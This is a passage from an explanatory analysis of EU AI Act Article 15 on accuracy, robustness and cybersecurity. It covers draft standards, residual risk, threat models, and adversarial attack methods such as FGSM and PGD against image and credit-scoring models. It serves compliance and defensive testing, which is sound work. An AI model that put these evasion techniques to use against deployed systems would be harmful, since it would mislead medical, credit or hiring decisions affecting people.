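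Sunlight and deliberate attacks should be tested differently, even though a single image cannot show which one caused the glare. Suppose one glare pattern in 1,000 hides the queue. If the sun produces all the patterns equally often, the system works on 99.9% of evenings with glare. A person who discovers the bad pattern can reproduce it every evening and make the system fail each time. A test for sunlight should therefore sample likely conditions, while a test for attacks should search for the worst one. A hood over the lens may block the sun, whose path is known, but a person with a lamp can move. A second sensor in the road surface would help in both cases.

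The list in Article 15(5) concerns AI-specific vulnerabilities, so it also matters whether the weakness to glare is specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that a program with rules written by people replaces the model. If the weakness disappears, it is AI-specific. A lamp that turns the whole image white would defeat both the model and the program, so the general duty to resist third parties would apply but the AI-specific measures would not. Weakness to a faint glare that leaves the cars visible and misleads only the trained model would be AI-specific. This test is a scholarly proposal, and its result depends on how good the imagined rules are.

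### Two sets of standards

The harmonised standards meant to support the Act follow the same division. These are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning its system is assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers unless shown otherwise. Cybersecurity has its own standard, prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC sent to its members for comments and a vote (the enquiry stage) in May 2026.

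Another series, prEN 18229, covers robustness. The Commission's request lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, but the committee initially combined them in Part 2. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the working group had a final version of that part and was about to send it to the Commission before the enquiry.

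The plan then changed. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg, gave the series three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, with none on accuracy or robustness. Part 5, on robustness, began as a new project on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. DIN gives the same starting date for Part 4, on accuracy. The committee therefore appears to have divided the old Part 2 and given its number to transparency. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary under that title describes transparency.

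Part 5 will have to define what "robustness" covers. Tamponi and colleagues report that ISO/IEC 25059 includes adversarial data among the threats to robustness. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which would include an attack. If Part 5 adopted either approach, it would overlap with prEN 18282. Tamponi and colleagues also doubt that a general standard can be specific enough, and propose adding standards for particular fields.

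In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC aimed to have the AI Act standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Part 5 will almost certainly miss that date. Even Part 3, on human oversight, was in public enquiry in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN.

A robustness standard could still arrive before Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027. The quality management standard, EN 18286, failed its vote in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, yet Portail Qualité listed it as published by July. If Part 5 comes later than prEN 18282, providers may for a time have a presumption of conformity for resistance to attacks but still have to make their own case that their systems can handle unintended disturbances, such as a new scanner or fog.

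## How much resilience is "appropriate"

Software that reads X-rays will get some blurred or altered images wrong. Article 15 does not specify how many errors are too many. It describes the required level of resilience in three phrases, which have to be read together with Articles 8 and 9.

### The three phrases

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to be "resilient" to attacks and the technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

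Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 1 as a general principle that the other two paragraphs make more specific. On this reading, appropriate resilience to faults means "as resilient as possible", while appropriate resilience to attacks depends on the circumstances and the risks. The relevant risks are to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider's own financial losses do not count. The circumstances include anything known or foreseeable that could affect cybersecurity. A cloud service that accepts X-rays from anyone therefore needs more protection than the same model on a computer with no network connection.

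CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 defines "circumstances" more narrowly, as "situational, short-term" conditions, and puts long-term factors under "environment". But its clause on relevant circumstances covers the system's operational context and deployment. The definition probably needs correcting, since a long-term condition such as a permanent internet connection is clearly relevant to the risk of attack.

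Article 8(1) adds that compliance must take into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuous process of identifying risks, reducing them and checking what remains. Article 9(5) requires this residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable". According to Teichmann's 2026 journal article, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the provider first removes or reduces risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then adds controls or warnings for the rest. Under Article 9(4), the measures must also strike an "appropriate balance", because a measure that helps with one requirement can make another harder to meet.

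The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus described earlier, added Article 42(3) but left the wording of Articles 8, 9 and 15 unchanged. Under Article 42(3), if a product also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, meeting that law's conditions can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. According to a recital, this holds only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements, the same limit that applies to certificates under the Cybersecurity Act.

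### Why the Act does not require immunity

The argument that a high-risk system may lawfully remain vulnerable to some adversarial examples has five premises:

1. Paragraphs 1 and 5 of Article 15 require an appropriate level of cybersecurity and appropriate solutions, and both are matters of degree.
2. Article 8(1) ties the requirements to the state of the art, and no known method protects complex models against every attack. Nolte and colleagues give two reasons: nobody can foresee all attacks, and attackers adapt to defences.
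3. Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain.
4. Article 15(5) lists measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, which would have little purpose if the law required every attack to fail.
5. The Act bans some AI practices and allows high-risk systems under conditions. If immunity were one of the conditions, the Act would in effect ban most high-risk systems that use neural networks.

It follows that finding one adversarial example does not prove a breach of Article 15.

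Article 15 seems to require a level of resilience that is appropriate, not resilience to every attack. Paragraph 1 applies "appropriate" to the level the system achieves, and the recital on cybersecurity, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks". A stricter reading, though hard to reconcile with paragraph 1, is that the first sentence of paragraph 5 says systems "shall be resilient" and that "appropriate" describes only the solutions. A provider would then be in breach whenever an attack succeeded, however sensible its precautions.

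The second premise is the weakest because it does not hold for every model. If a credit-scoring formula has only five inputs, its provider may be able to check every change an applicant could make, and leaving a known weakness in place would be difficult to defend. The provider also chooses the model, so if a simple one works almost as well as a neural network and is much harder to fool, a regulator could reasonably ask why the provider chose the network.

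The argument also leaves open what happens when the best available measures are not good enough, and Teichmann's two answers are hard to reconcile. He writes that a provider should not deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot make its residual risk acceptable. But he suggests of an AI system that balances an electricity grid that, if nobody knows how to remove a risk, the provider might argue that it is "as low as reasonably practicable" and therefore acceptable for now. This principle from safety engineering requires reducing a risk until the burden of any further step would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

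The first answer fits Article 9(5) better, because a risk can be impossible to reduce and still be unacceptable. Suppose police use face recognition to search camera recordings, an attacker can make the system name an innocent person, and there is no known way to fix the model. A wrongful arrest would still be unacceptable, and the provider could require officers to confirm each match by other means, or withdraw the product.

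### Whether the duty is stricter for faults than for attacks

Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 is slightly stricter about faults than about attacks, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because providers can mostly control faults but have less control over attacks by outsiders.

The wording does differ, but the explanation for the difference is only partly convincing. A provider can control how its system responds to fog at a road junction or a lamp pointed at the camera, but not whether either occurs. The stronger part of the explanation is that attackers, unlike fog, adapt, so a measure that works against fog is more likely to keep working than one that works against an attacker.

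Articles 8 and 9 also narrow the gap between the two standards, because they apply to both duties. Nolte and colleagues accept that "as resilient as possible" leaves room for residual risk and for balancing one requirement against another. Teichmann reads "as far as possible", a similar phrase in the rule on feedback loops, to mean "as low as reasonably practicable", and "appropriate" to mean as good as currently achievable. If he is right on both points, the two standards are almost the same.

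In practice, the duty concerning attacks may even be the more demanding one. The traffic camera from the previous section fails on one glare pattern in 1,000, so over 10,000 evenings it would fail about ten times by chance. Someone who used that pattern on 100 of those evenings would cause 100 failures. Each failure harms drivers equally whatever its cause, so a provider that wants the same residual risk from both causes has to do much more about the attacker. If nobody has a motive to attack, it has to do more about chance failures.

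The difference in wording could still matter when a measure is feasible but brings only a small benefit. Suppose a second sensor would prevent one failure a year. If fog causes that failure, the requirement to be "as resilient as possible" is a reason to install the sensor. If an attacker causes it, the provider can more easily argue that the sensor is disproportionate to the risk. Nolte and colleagues therefore seem right about the text, but their claim does not mean that providers can spend less effort on defending against attacks.

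### Three readings of "state of the art"

The state of the art is an awkward standard for adversarial robustness because even the best defences still fail often. The phrase could mean the best published result, common practice, or what is feasible for the product in question. There is support for each reading in Teichmann's article, which refers to the "cutting edge of science and technology", to what competent peers do, and to knowledge "reasonably available to practitioners".

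Suppose, using invented figures, that software for finding fractures gets 93% of ordinary X-rays right. Its provider has trained it to resist small changes to the pixels, and its robust accuracy is 40%, meaning that it gets 40% of test images right under every attack the testers tried. The best published method would raise robust accuracy to 60% but reduce accuracy on ordinary X-rays to 88%. Most competing products have no such defence and a robust accuracy of 10%. The scanner could also digitally sign each image so that the software would reject any file altered afterwards. This would be cheap, but the provider has not done it.

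| Reading | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best published result | 40% against 60% | Falls short |
| Common practice | 40% against 10% | Passes |
| Feasible for this product | Cheap digital signatures are missing | Falls short until the provider adds them |

The first reading could make the product worse for patients. With no attacks, the published method would produce 50 more errors per 1,000 X-rays. If all errors count equally, it would reduce total errors only when attackers had altered more than one image in five. Nolte and colleagues note that some researchers dispute that robustness has to reduce accuracy, but a provider has to choose among the methods that exist. Article 9(4) would let this provider argue that the published method strikes the wrong balance. The words "generally acknowledged" also count against using a single new paper as the benchmark, especially when nobody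 else has tried to break its defence.

If common practice means whatever most companies do, it is too lenient a standard, because an industry could keep it low by doing nothing. Tamponi and colleagues use a better definition, "widely accepted good practice at a given time". Experts may accept a practice as good even though most companies neglect it. If experts generally recommended digital signatures, a provider could not justify leaving them out by showing that its competitors do the same.

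The third reading considers the product's intended purpose, as Article 8(1) requires. It also considers the product as a whole, because Article 15 applies to the system and not only to the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Signatures do not improve the model's robust accuracy, but they stop an attacker who alters files after the scan. They would not stop someone who controls the scanner, so the provider would still need to consider that attack.

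Under this reading, any company could claim that better protection was not feasible. Article 17(2), as amended by the Omnibus, lets smaller companies run simpler quality management systems, but they must still respect the "level of protection required". They therefore cannot use a limited budget to justify less protection than is feasible for the product.

The most plausible interpretation combines the second and third readings. A provider would start from what experts accept as good practice, then consider what suits its product. Article 8(1) requires the provider to take the state of the art "into account", so it may depart from good practice if it has sound reasons.

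Following good practice may not be enough, however. Under a recital of the Omnibus, safeguards against AI-generated non-consensual intimate images are adequate if they both match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the problem. The recital does not apply to Article 15, but it shows that lawmakers do not always consider state-of-the-art measures sufficient.

Teichmann expects residual risk to fall as the state of the art improves, because providers have to adopt better defences as they become available. Attacks also improve, so an unchanged product can become riskier. Article 9(1) makes risk management continuous, so a provider has to reconsider its earlier judgement when somebody publishes a stronger attack.

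### Principles 3 and 4 of the draft standard

The introduction to prEN 18282 contains four principles for interpreting the standard, and the last two concern the level of protection. Principle 3 states that security techniques are still developing and are more mature for some types of AI system than for others. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures, as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation.

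This allows for the digital signatures in the X-ray example. If no training method made the model robust without a serious loss of accuracy, the provider could explain this and protect the images with signatures instead. To justify the choice usefully, the provider would name the training technique, explain why it does not work for this product and show what the alternative achieves. A statement that robust training is "too difficult" would give an assessor little to check. The principle does not set a threshold for how difficult or expensive a technique must be to no longer count as reasonably attainable.

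Principle 4 states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the standard does not provide "guarantees against all possible attacks". It aims for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art. This is consistent with the argument that the Act does not require immunity, but it does not independently support that argument, because the standard is meant to put the Act into practice. Since mitigation must be "evidence-based", a provider still cannot rely on Principle 4 without having tested how well its measures work.

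According to its scope clause, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. These probably don't include numerical thresholds for different products, since the section on acceptance criteria shares a page with four other headings. The draft leaves overall risk management to a separate process. A companion draft, prEN 18288, covers risk management, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), so a provider may need both standards to decide whether a residual risk is acceptable.

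### The dispute over general standards

Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 for setting goals without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The Act leaves these details to standards, but most of the planned standards are "horizontal", meaning they apply to all kinds of AI systems in all sectors. Tamponi and colleagues fear that providers will then choose their own tests and comply only superficially.

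The distinction between "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", introduced in the previous section, is meant to make these choices explicit. What must stay stable depends on the product. It might be the share of selected videos that are safe for a filter that chooses children's videos, or the share of shoplifters found for a system that detects them. The relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The provider then has to set a tolerance, which should be smaller where errors are more dangerous.

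Two medical studies show how much the tests can differ. Both used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in images. One tested a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples against six attacks, each at three strengths. The other trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in China, then tested it on American X-rays. Both compared how well the model separated sick from healthy patients before and after the attacks or the switch to American images.

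The comparison supports the case for specific tests, but it does not show that the tuberculosis model does not need attack tests, because the researchers chose which questions to study. If both models became high-risk products, both would have to satisfy Article 15(4) and (5). A standard that let providers choose disturbances by context would have to prevent them from leaving out inconvenient ones.

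According to Tamponi and colleagues, a 2024 report on AI Act standards by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, calls for a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. The requirements should still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide providers in choosing tests. Tamponi and colleagues think it is hardly feasible for requirements to be both this general and this prescriptive, but they accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain.

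The standards are already late, which is a serious argument for general rules. Writing separate thresholds for recruitment, credit scoring, medical imaging and every other high-risk use would take even longer, and a new attack could make a threshold obsolete soon after publication. General rules can at least require every provider to identify relevant attacks, test against them and explain the results. However, they do not settle whether 40% robust accuracy is enough for an X-ray product, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

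The Commission's formal request for the standards partly supports Tamponi and colleagues. It calls for verifiable specifications and testing procedures, and for field-specific rules where relevant. Where the standards cannot cover every use, they should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that would set common terms and principles, and more specific ones that would list the likely disturbances in each field, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good practices, benchmarks and advice on supervised test environments. Providers could propose new methods and report their experiences without waiting for the next revision of a standard.

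The repository could keep up with new attacks better than a printed threshold. But it would be only informative, so following its advice would not create a presumption of conformity. Companies would also have an interest in recommending methods that suit their own products. For adversarial robustness, the repository would need to record which defences later failed, as well as which looked promising when proposed. Tamponi and colleagues do say it should include the limitations of each practice.

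Their criticism predates the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, which addresses part of it with separate sections on choosing relevant attacks, designing tests and stating what the attacker knows. Their complaint about missing thresholds seems likely to remain valid.

### Guidelines and benchmarks

Article 96(1)(a) requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 15, among other provisions. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have published any. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents its guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help companies decide whether a system is high-risk under Article 6, but not how resilient a high-risk system must be. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further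 guidelines would follow to help companies comply.

There is also no sign of an official benchmark under Article 15(2), which sets no deadline. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act does not define an appropriate benchmark or specify who should maintain one. Researchers have built their own, such as RobustBench, which compares how well models resist adversarial attacks. Providers can use these voluntarily, but a good score on a public photo dataset does not show that an X-ray product is safe enough.

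If the standards are delayed further, the Commission can instead adopt common specifications under Article 41, which Teichmann describes as a quicker way to set out state-of-the-art practices. It could use them to set thresholds itself, but it would have to find numbers that suit products as different as fracture detectors and credit-scoring systems.

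## What the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do

The invented X-ray product's robust accuracy of 40% means little without a description of the attacker. The same model might score 80% against someone who can submit one image a day and 5% against someone who has its parameters. Testers therefore write a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If the permitted changes are not stated, for example, a critic could refute the claim by swapping the X-ray for another patient's.

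### The parts of a threat model

The attacker may want any error or a particular one. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), C(x′) is the model's answer for the altered input and y is the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y*, the class the attacker wants. With two classes, any error produces the other class, but it still matters which class is mistaken for the other. Someone making a false insurance claim needs the model to classify a healthy bone as fractured and gains nothing from the opposite mistake.

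*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker with scores can submit inputs and see the probabilities, so if "fracture" drops from 0.90 to 0.88, they know their last change helped. An attacker who sees only decisions would get "fracture" both times and learn much less. Each level calls for different algorithms. Some attackers cannot query the model at all and have to rely on attacks developed on another model transferring to it, a setting that *SoK* (2024), a study of attacker knowledge, lists as "no-box".

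A threat model should also limit the number of queries and specify the permitted changes, either with a perturbation budget or with a rule. In malware detection, Carlini and colleagues note, the attacker may change a program a great deal as long as it still does its harmful work. It also matters whether the attacker can edit the model's input directly or can only change the scene in front of the camera.

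Researchers judge a defence by the threat model its designers chose, so an attack that exceeds that model's limits does not refute their claim. A provider has less freedom to choose the threat model. Article 15(5) requires technical solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks, so it is not enough to withstand an attacker weaker than these warrant.

### Three distances on three pixels

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and an attacker changes them to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The pixels change by 0.1, 0 and 0.2.

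| Distance | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.2 | How many pixels changed |
| L2 | √(0.1² + 0² + 0.2²) | About 0.22 | Whether one pixel changed a lot or many changed a little |
| L0 | Number of changed pixels | 2 | How much each pixel changed |

Budgets measured with different distances are not comparable. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows an L2 distance of up to 0.1 × √3, or about 0.17, on an image with three pixels, and up to 10 on an image with 10,000 pixels.

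All three distances compare pixels position by position, so a small movement can produce a large distance. If a bright line moves one pixel to the right, the values 0, 1, 0 become 0, 0, 1. The L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, although a person sees the same line. Rotating an X-ray by a few degrees can also exceed any small budget, so a test with a budget of 8/255 does not measure robustness to rotation.

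A change that is small by these distances can also alter the meaning of the input. Suppose a hairline fracture appears as one pixel slightly darker than its neighbours, with values of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.50. Raising the middle value by 0.03 erases the fracture and stays within 8/255, which is about 0.031. A model that then answers "no fracture" has read the image correctly, and a radiologist would make the same mistake about the patient. Such an attack is closer to forging a payslip than to causing a model error. Adding the word "no" before "signs of fracture" in a written report has a similar effect.

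Carlini and colleagues accept that these budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum. They consider it almost certain that a model that fails against tiny changes will also fail against more realistic attacks. This argument is convincing when the attacker can edit image files, but less so when the attacker is a loan applicant, who cannot adjust every number in a credit file by a small amount.

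### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on cryptography, a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows its whole design and lacks only a key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning, so testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. Fresh random noise for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random number added to every score does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing observed scores with expected ones.

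One objection to assuming white-box access is that real attackers seldom have the model's parameters. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that third parties had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that threat models should account for what an attack costs, because real attackers use simple tactics.

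The objection is right about typical access, but keeping the parameters secret is weak protection. In the survey, 7.7% of respondents said their models were public from the start, and 48.1% said they took a model from a third party and trained it further (the groups may overlap). The survey does not establish how many of those starting models were public, but an attacker can download any that were. A secret model can also leak, and its parameters are hard to replace. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) warns that fixing a vulnerable model may require expensive retraining and may not be possible.

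Attackers can also attack a model without its parameters. They can develop an adversarial example on their own model and hope that it transfers to the target, although Musser and colleagues note that attacks may not transfer well between locally adapted versions of a model. They can instead query the target repeatedly. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the conditions for a black-box attack held for 34.6% of respondents. With enough queries, an attacker can train a copy of the model on the target's answers and compute gradients on the copy.

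Limiting queries helps defend against black-box attacks. Of the 11 such attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey results, eight needed 100 to 1,000 queries and only two needed fewer. In the survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed third parties no queries, just under 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many allowed unlimited queries. Grosse and colleagues still advise against basing a security assessment on a setting that is easy to change.

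The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not what resources it takes to break it. Article 15 is about risk, which depends on the resources and access an attack requires. A provider therefore has reason to run both a white-box test, to find out how fragile the model is if its details leak, and a test with realistic access, to estimate the current risk.

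### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. The same attack can have a success rate of 1% per attempt and 63% per target with 100 attempts, so a test report has to state which rate it gives.

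A limit of five attempts per account therefore provides real protection, unless the attacker can open 20 accounts.

Attempts are often not independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same image, submitting that image again achieves nothing. If 1% of X-rays are vulnerable to an attack and the rest are immune, repeating the attack on an immune one will never work. But an attacker who learns from each answer can do much better than the formula predicts.

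The formula also shows the limits of random testing. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Small tests of an attack have the same problem. Even if the true success rate were 3%, 100 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time.

### Who is an "unauthorised third party"?

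The Act does not define "unauthorised third parties", the people whose attacks Article 15(5) requires systems to withstand. On a narrow reading, the phrase means outsiders who have no permission to use the system. On a broad reading, it means anyone other than the provider who has no permission to alter the system's behaviour, even if they are allowed to use it.

The narrow reading fits the grammar better, because "unauthorised" describes the person and not the act. However, the paragraph also lists adversarial examples, which attackers can often submit through the same channel as everyone else. If the paragraph excluded anyone with permission to submit an input, it would miss many of the people best placed to use adversarial examples. The sentence listing the attacks, as the European Commission reproduces it, does not repeat "third parties", so it may apply regardless of who designed the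 input. But it could also simply be spelling out the duty in the paragraph's first sentence.

The recitals do not settle the matter, because "third party" has no single meaning in the Act. In the text published by the Council of the EU, recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties", which suggests that intent matters. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77* again has "unauthorised third parties". Recital 84 mentions a "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party", which implies that even the deployer is a third party in relation to the provider. But that recital concerns who takes on a provider's duties, and recitals 89 and 90 use "third parties" for suppliers.

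A job applicant is the easiest attacker to count as an unauthorised third party. Applicants belong to neither the software company nor the employer, and an invitation to apply is not permission to manipulate the ranking. One objection is that employers expect applicants to present themselves well. Musser and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with people who wear sunglasses to make face recognition harder, which may be an attack or ordinary behaviour. Rewriting a CV more clearly is ordinary behaviour, but adding invisible keywords that only the model reads exploits a vulnerability.

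A patient is also an outsider, and seems to be covered if they alter an X-ray file before giving it to the hospital. The argument against covering patients is that they usually only supply the subject of the image and do not use the system. A patient who moves during the scan causes an error under Article 15(4), which mentions "interaction with natural persons".

It is harder to classify a deployer's own employee, such as a hospital worker who alters images to justify more expensive treatment. In ordinary language, employees are part of the hospital, which can discipline them and restrict their access. But if recital 84 is a guide, the hospital is a third party, and so presumably are its staff. The narrow reading excludes employees who are allowed to use the software, but it is less clear whether it excludes those who are not.

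An authorised user can also exceed what is permitted. A loan officer may enter applications, but the bank has not allowed them to try 50 versions of one application until the system approves it. The officer is still authorised on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading the permission covers only honest entries. Nolte and colleagues treat jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a language model's restrictions, as a matter of cybersecurity. This supports the broad reading, since the person attempting the jailbreak may be an authorised user.

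The broad reading fits the list of attacks better, though a court could still exclude employees. A provider would gain little from that exclusion, because Article 9 separately requires it to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Threat models for three high-risk uses

The following threat models are illustrations. A real one would depend on the product and on how the deployer uses it.

| | Ranking job applications | Scoring credit | Reading medical images |
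|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Applicant | Applicant or loan broker | Person who can alter stored images |
| Goal | A place on the shortlist | A score above the approval threshold | "Fracture" on a healthy bone, for a false insurance claim |
| Knowledge | Invitation or rejection only | Decision, sometimes the score | Scores, if the attacker can use the software; parameters, if the model is public |
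| Attempts | One per vacancy | A few per applicant, more for a broker | Many, if nobody monitors use |
| Permitted changes | Wording and layout, with a true career history | Facts the applicant controls, such as opening an account | Pixel changes that a radiologist would not notice |

A small L∞ budget suits only the medical case. For credit, the tester would list which entries an applicant can change and how much money or effort each change would take. For job applications, the tester needs to require the career history to stay the same, much as a malware tester requires the program to keep working.

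The number of attempts can also depend on how many customers the provider has. If 100 employers use the same ranking software, an applicant can make 100 attempts without applying to any employer twice. Each employer would see only one application, so none could detect the pattern alone. A broker with many clients can similarly make many attempts and learn from every decision.

### What is known about real attackers

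Musser and colleagues report the views of experts who met in July 2022. At that time, attacks on AI had occurred mostly in research settings, though there was some evidence that hackers had exploited deep-learning systems in practice. People had also been trying to evade spam filters for decades. The experts expected attacks to be most common where attackers could gain money or a strategic advantage. By that reasoning, credit scoring is a more likely target than software whose errors benefit nobody.

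The best-documented attacks are in security products. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, presents three real-world case studies, and its website provides screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages from one of them. For software that detects network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could still exploit the underlying weakness without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the ones that work best.

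Incident databases are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but these are alleged harms or near-harms of every kind, and many need not involve an attacker. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a larger collection of 6,639 classified records, limited to language models. About 95% of these come from databases of software vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability can exist without ever being exploited.

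Successful evasion is also easy to miss. Evasion of a credit model produces an ordinary-looking score, and the bank may notice nothing until the borrower stops paying. Even then, the default may look like an honest borrower's. A low number of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, and no evidence that they are common.

The survey by Grosse and colleagues measures opportunity instead. Respondents described their own systems and could report only the access they knew about. Grosse and colleagues counted employees and clients separately from third parties, so the survey's figures of 4.1% and 34.6% leave out attacks by insiders. They also did not analyse results by application, so the survey cannot show whether recruitment systems are more exposed than medical ones. Because access varied so much, they consider the words "where appropriate" in Article 15(5) crucial.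 They found no significant link between respondents' knowledge of security and how much access their systems allowed, and they take this as a reason for regulation.

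## The standard attacks used to test models

A tester needs an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples within the attacker limits set by the threat model. A successful search proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a failed search may mean either that the model is robust there or that the search was too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate that a stronger attack could lower.

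### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits in 2014. It computes the gradient of the loss once and changes every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Suppose three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the slopes are +0.3, −0.1 and +2.0, and ε is 0.03. The attack changes the pixels to 0.23, 0.47 and 0.93. The size of the slopes doesn't affect the result because an L∞ budget lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of the others. Moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss therefore raises it most, at least while the slopes stay constant.

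In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change to an input that fools the model.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for changing slopes by recomputing the gradient after every small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted one if a step goes too far. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. For example, a pixel with an original brightness of 0.50 and a budget of 0.03 may range from 0.47 to 0.53. If it starts at 0.512 and the slope stays positive, steps of 0.01 move it to 0.522 and then to 0.532, which the projection reduces to 0.530. A pixel with an original brightness of 0.99 can rise only to 1, the maximum. With an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient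 itself, and the projection scales down the whole change if it exceeds the budget.

A PGD run can stall at a point where the loss no longer rises but the model's answer is still correct. Testers therefore repeat the attack from other random starting points and count it as successful on an image if any run succeeds. Three runs of 20 steps each require about 60 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

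PGD's extra steps can make it much more effective than FGSM. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a teaching study, tested both attacks on a small network that classified 98.63% of clean digits correctly. At an L∞ budget of 0.15, accuracy fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD.

Even this PGD test may have been too weak. It used 20 steps of 0.01, so a pixel could move at most 0.20 from its random starting point. The permitted range was up to 0.30 wide, so a pixel that started at one end of the widest range could not reach the other. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), Madry and colleagues, who introduced PGD, argued that it can find the worst case within a threat model. Whether it does depends on its settings, and poor settings make a model look more robust than it is.

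### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD take the budget as given and try to cause an error within it. Minimum-distance attacks reverse the task and look for the smallest change δ that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖, provided that the model's answer for x + δ is wrong

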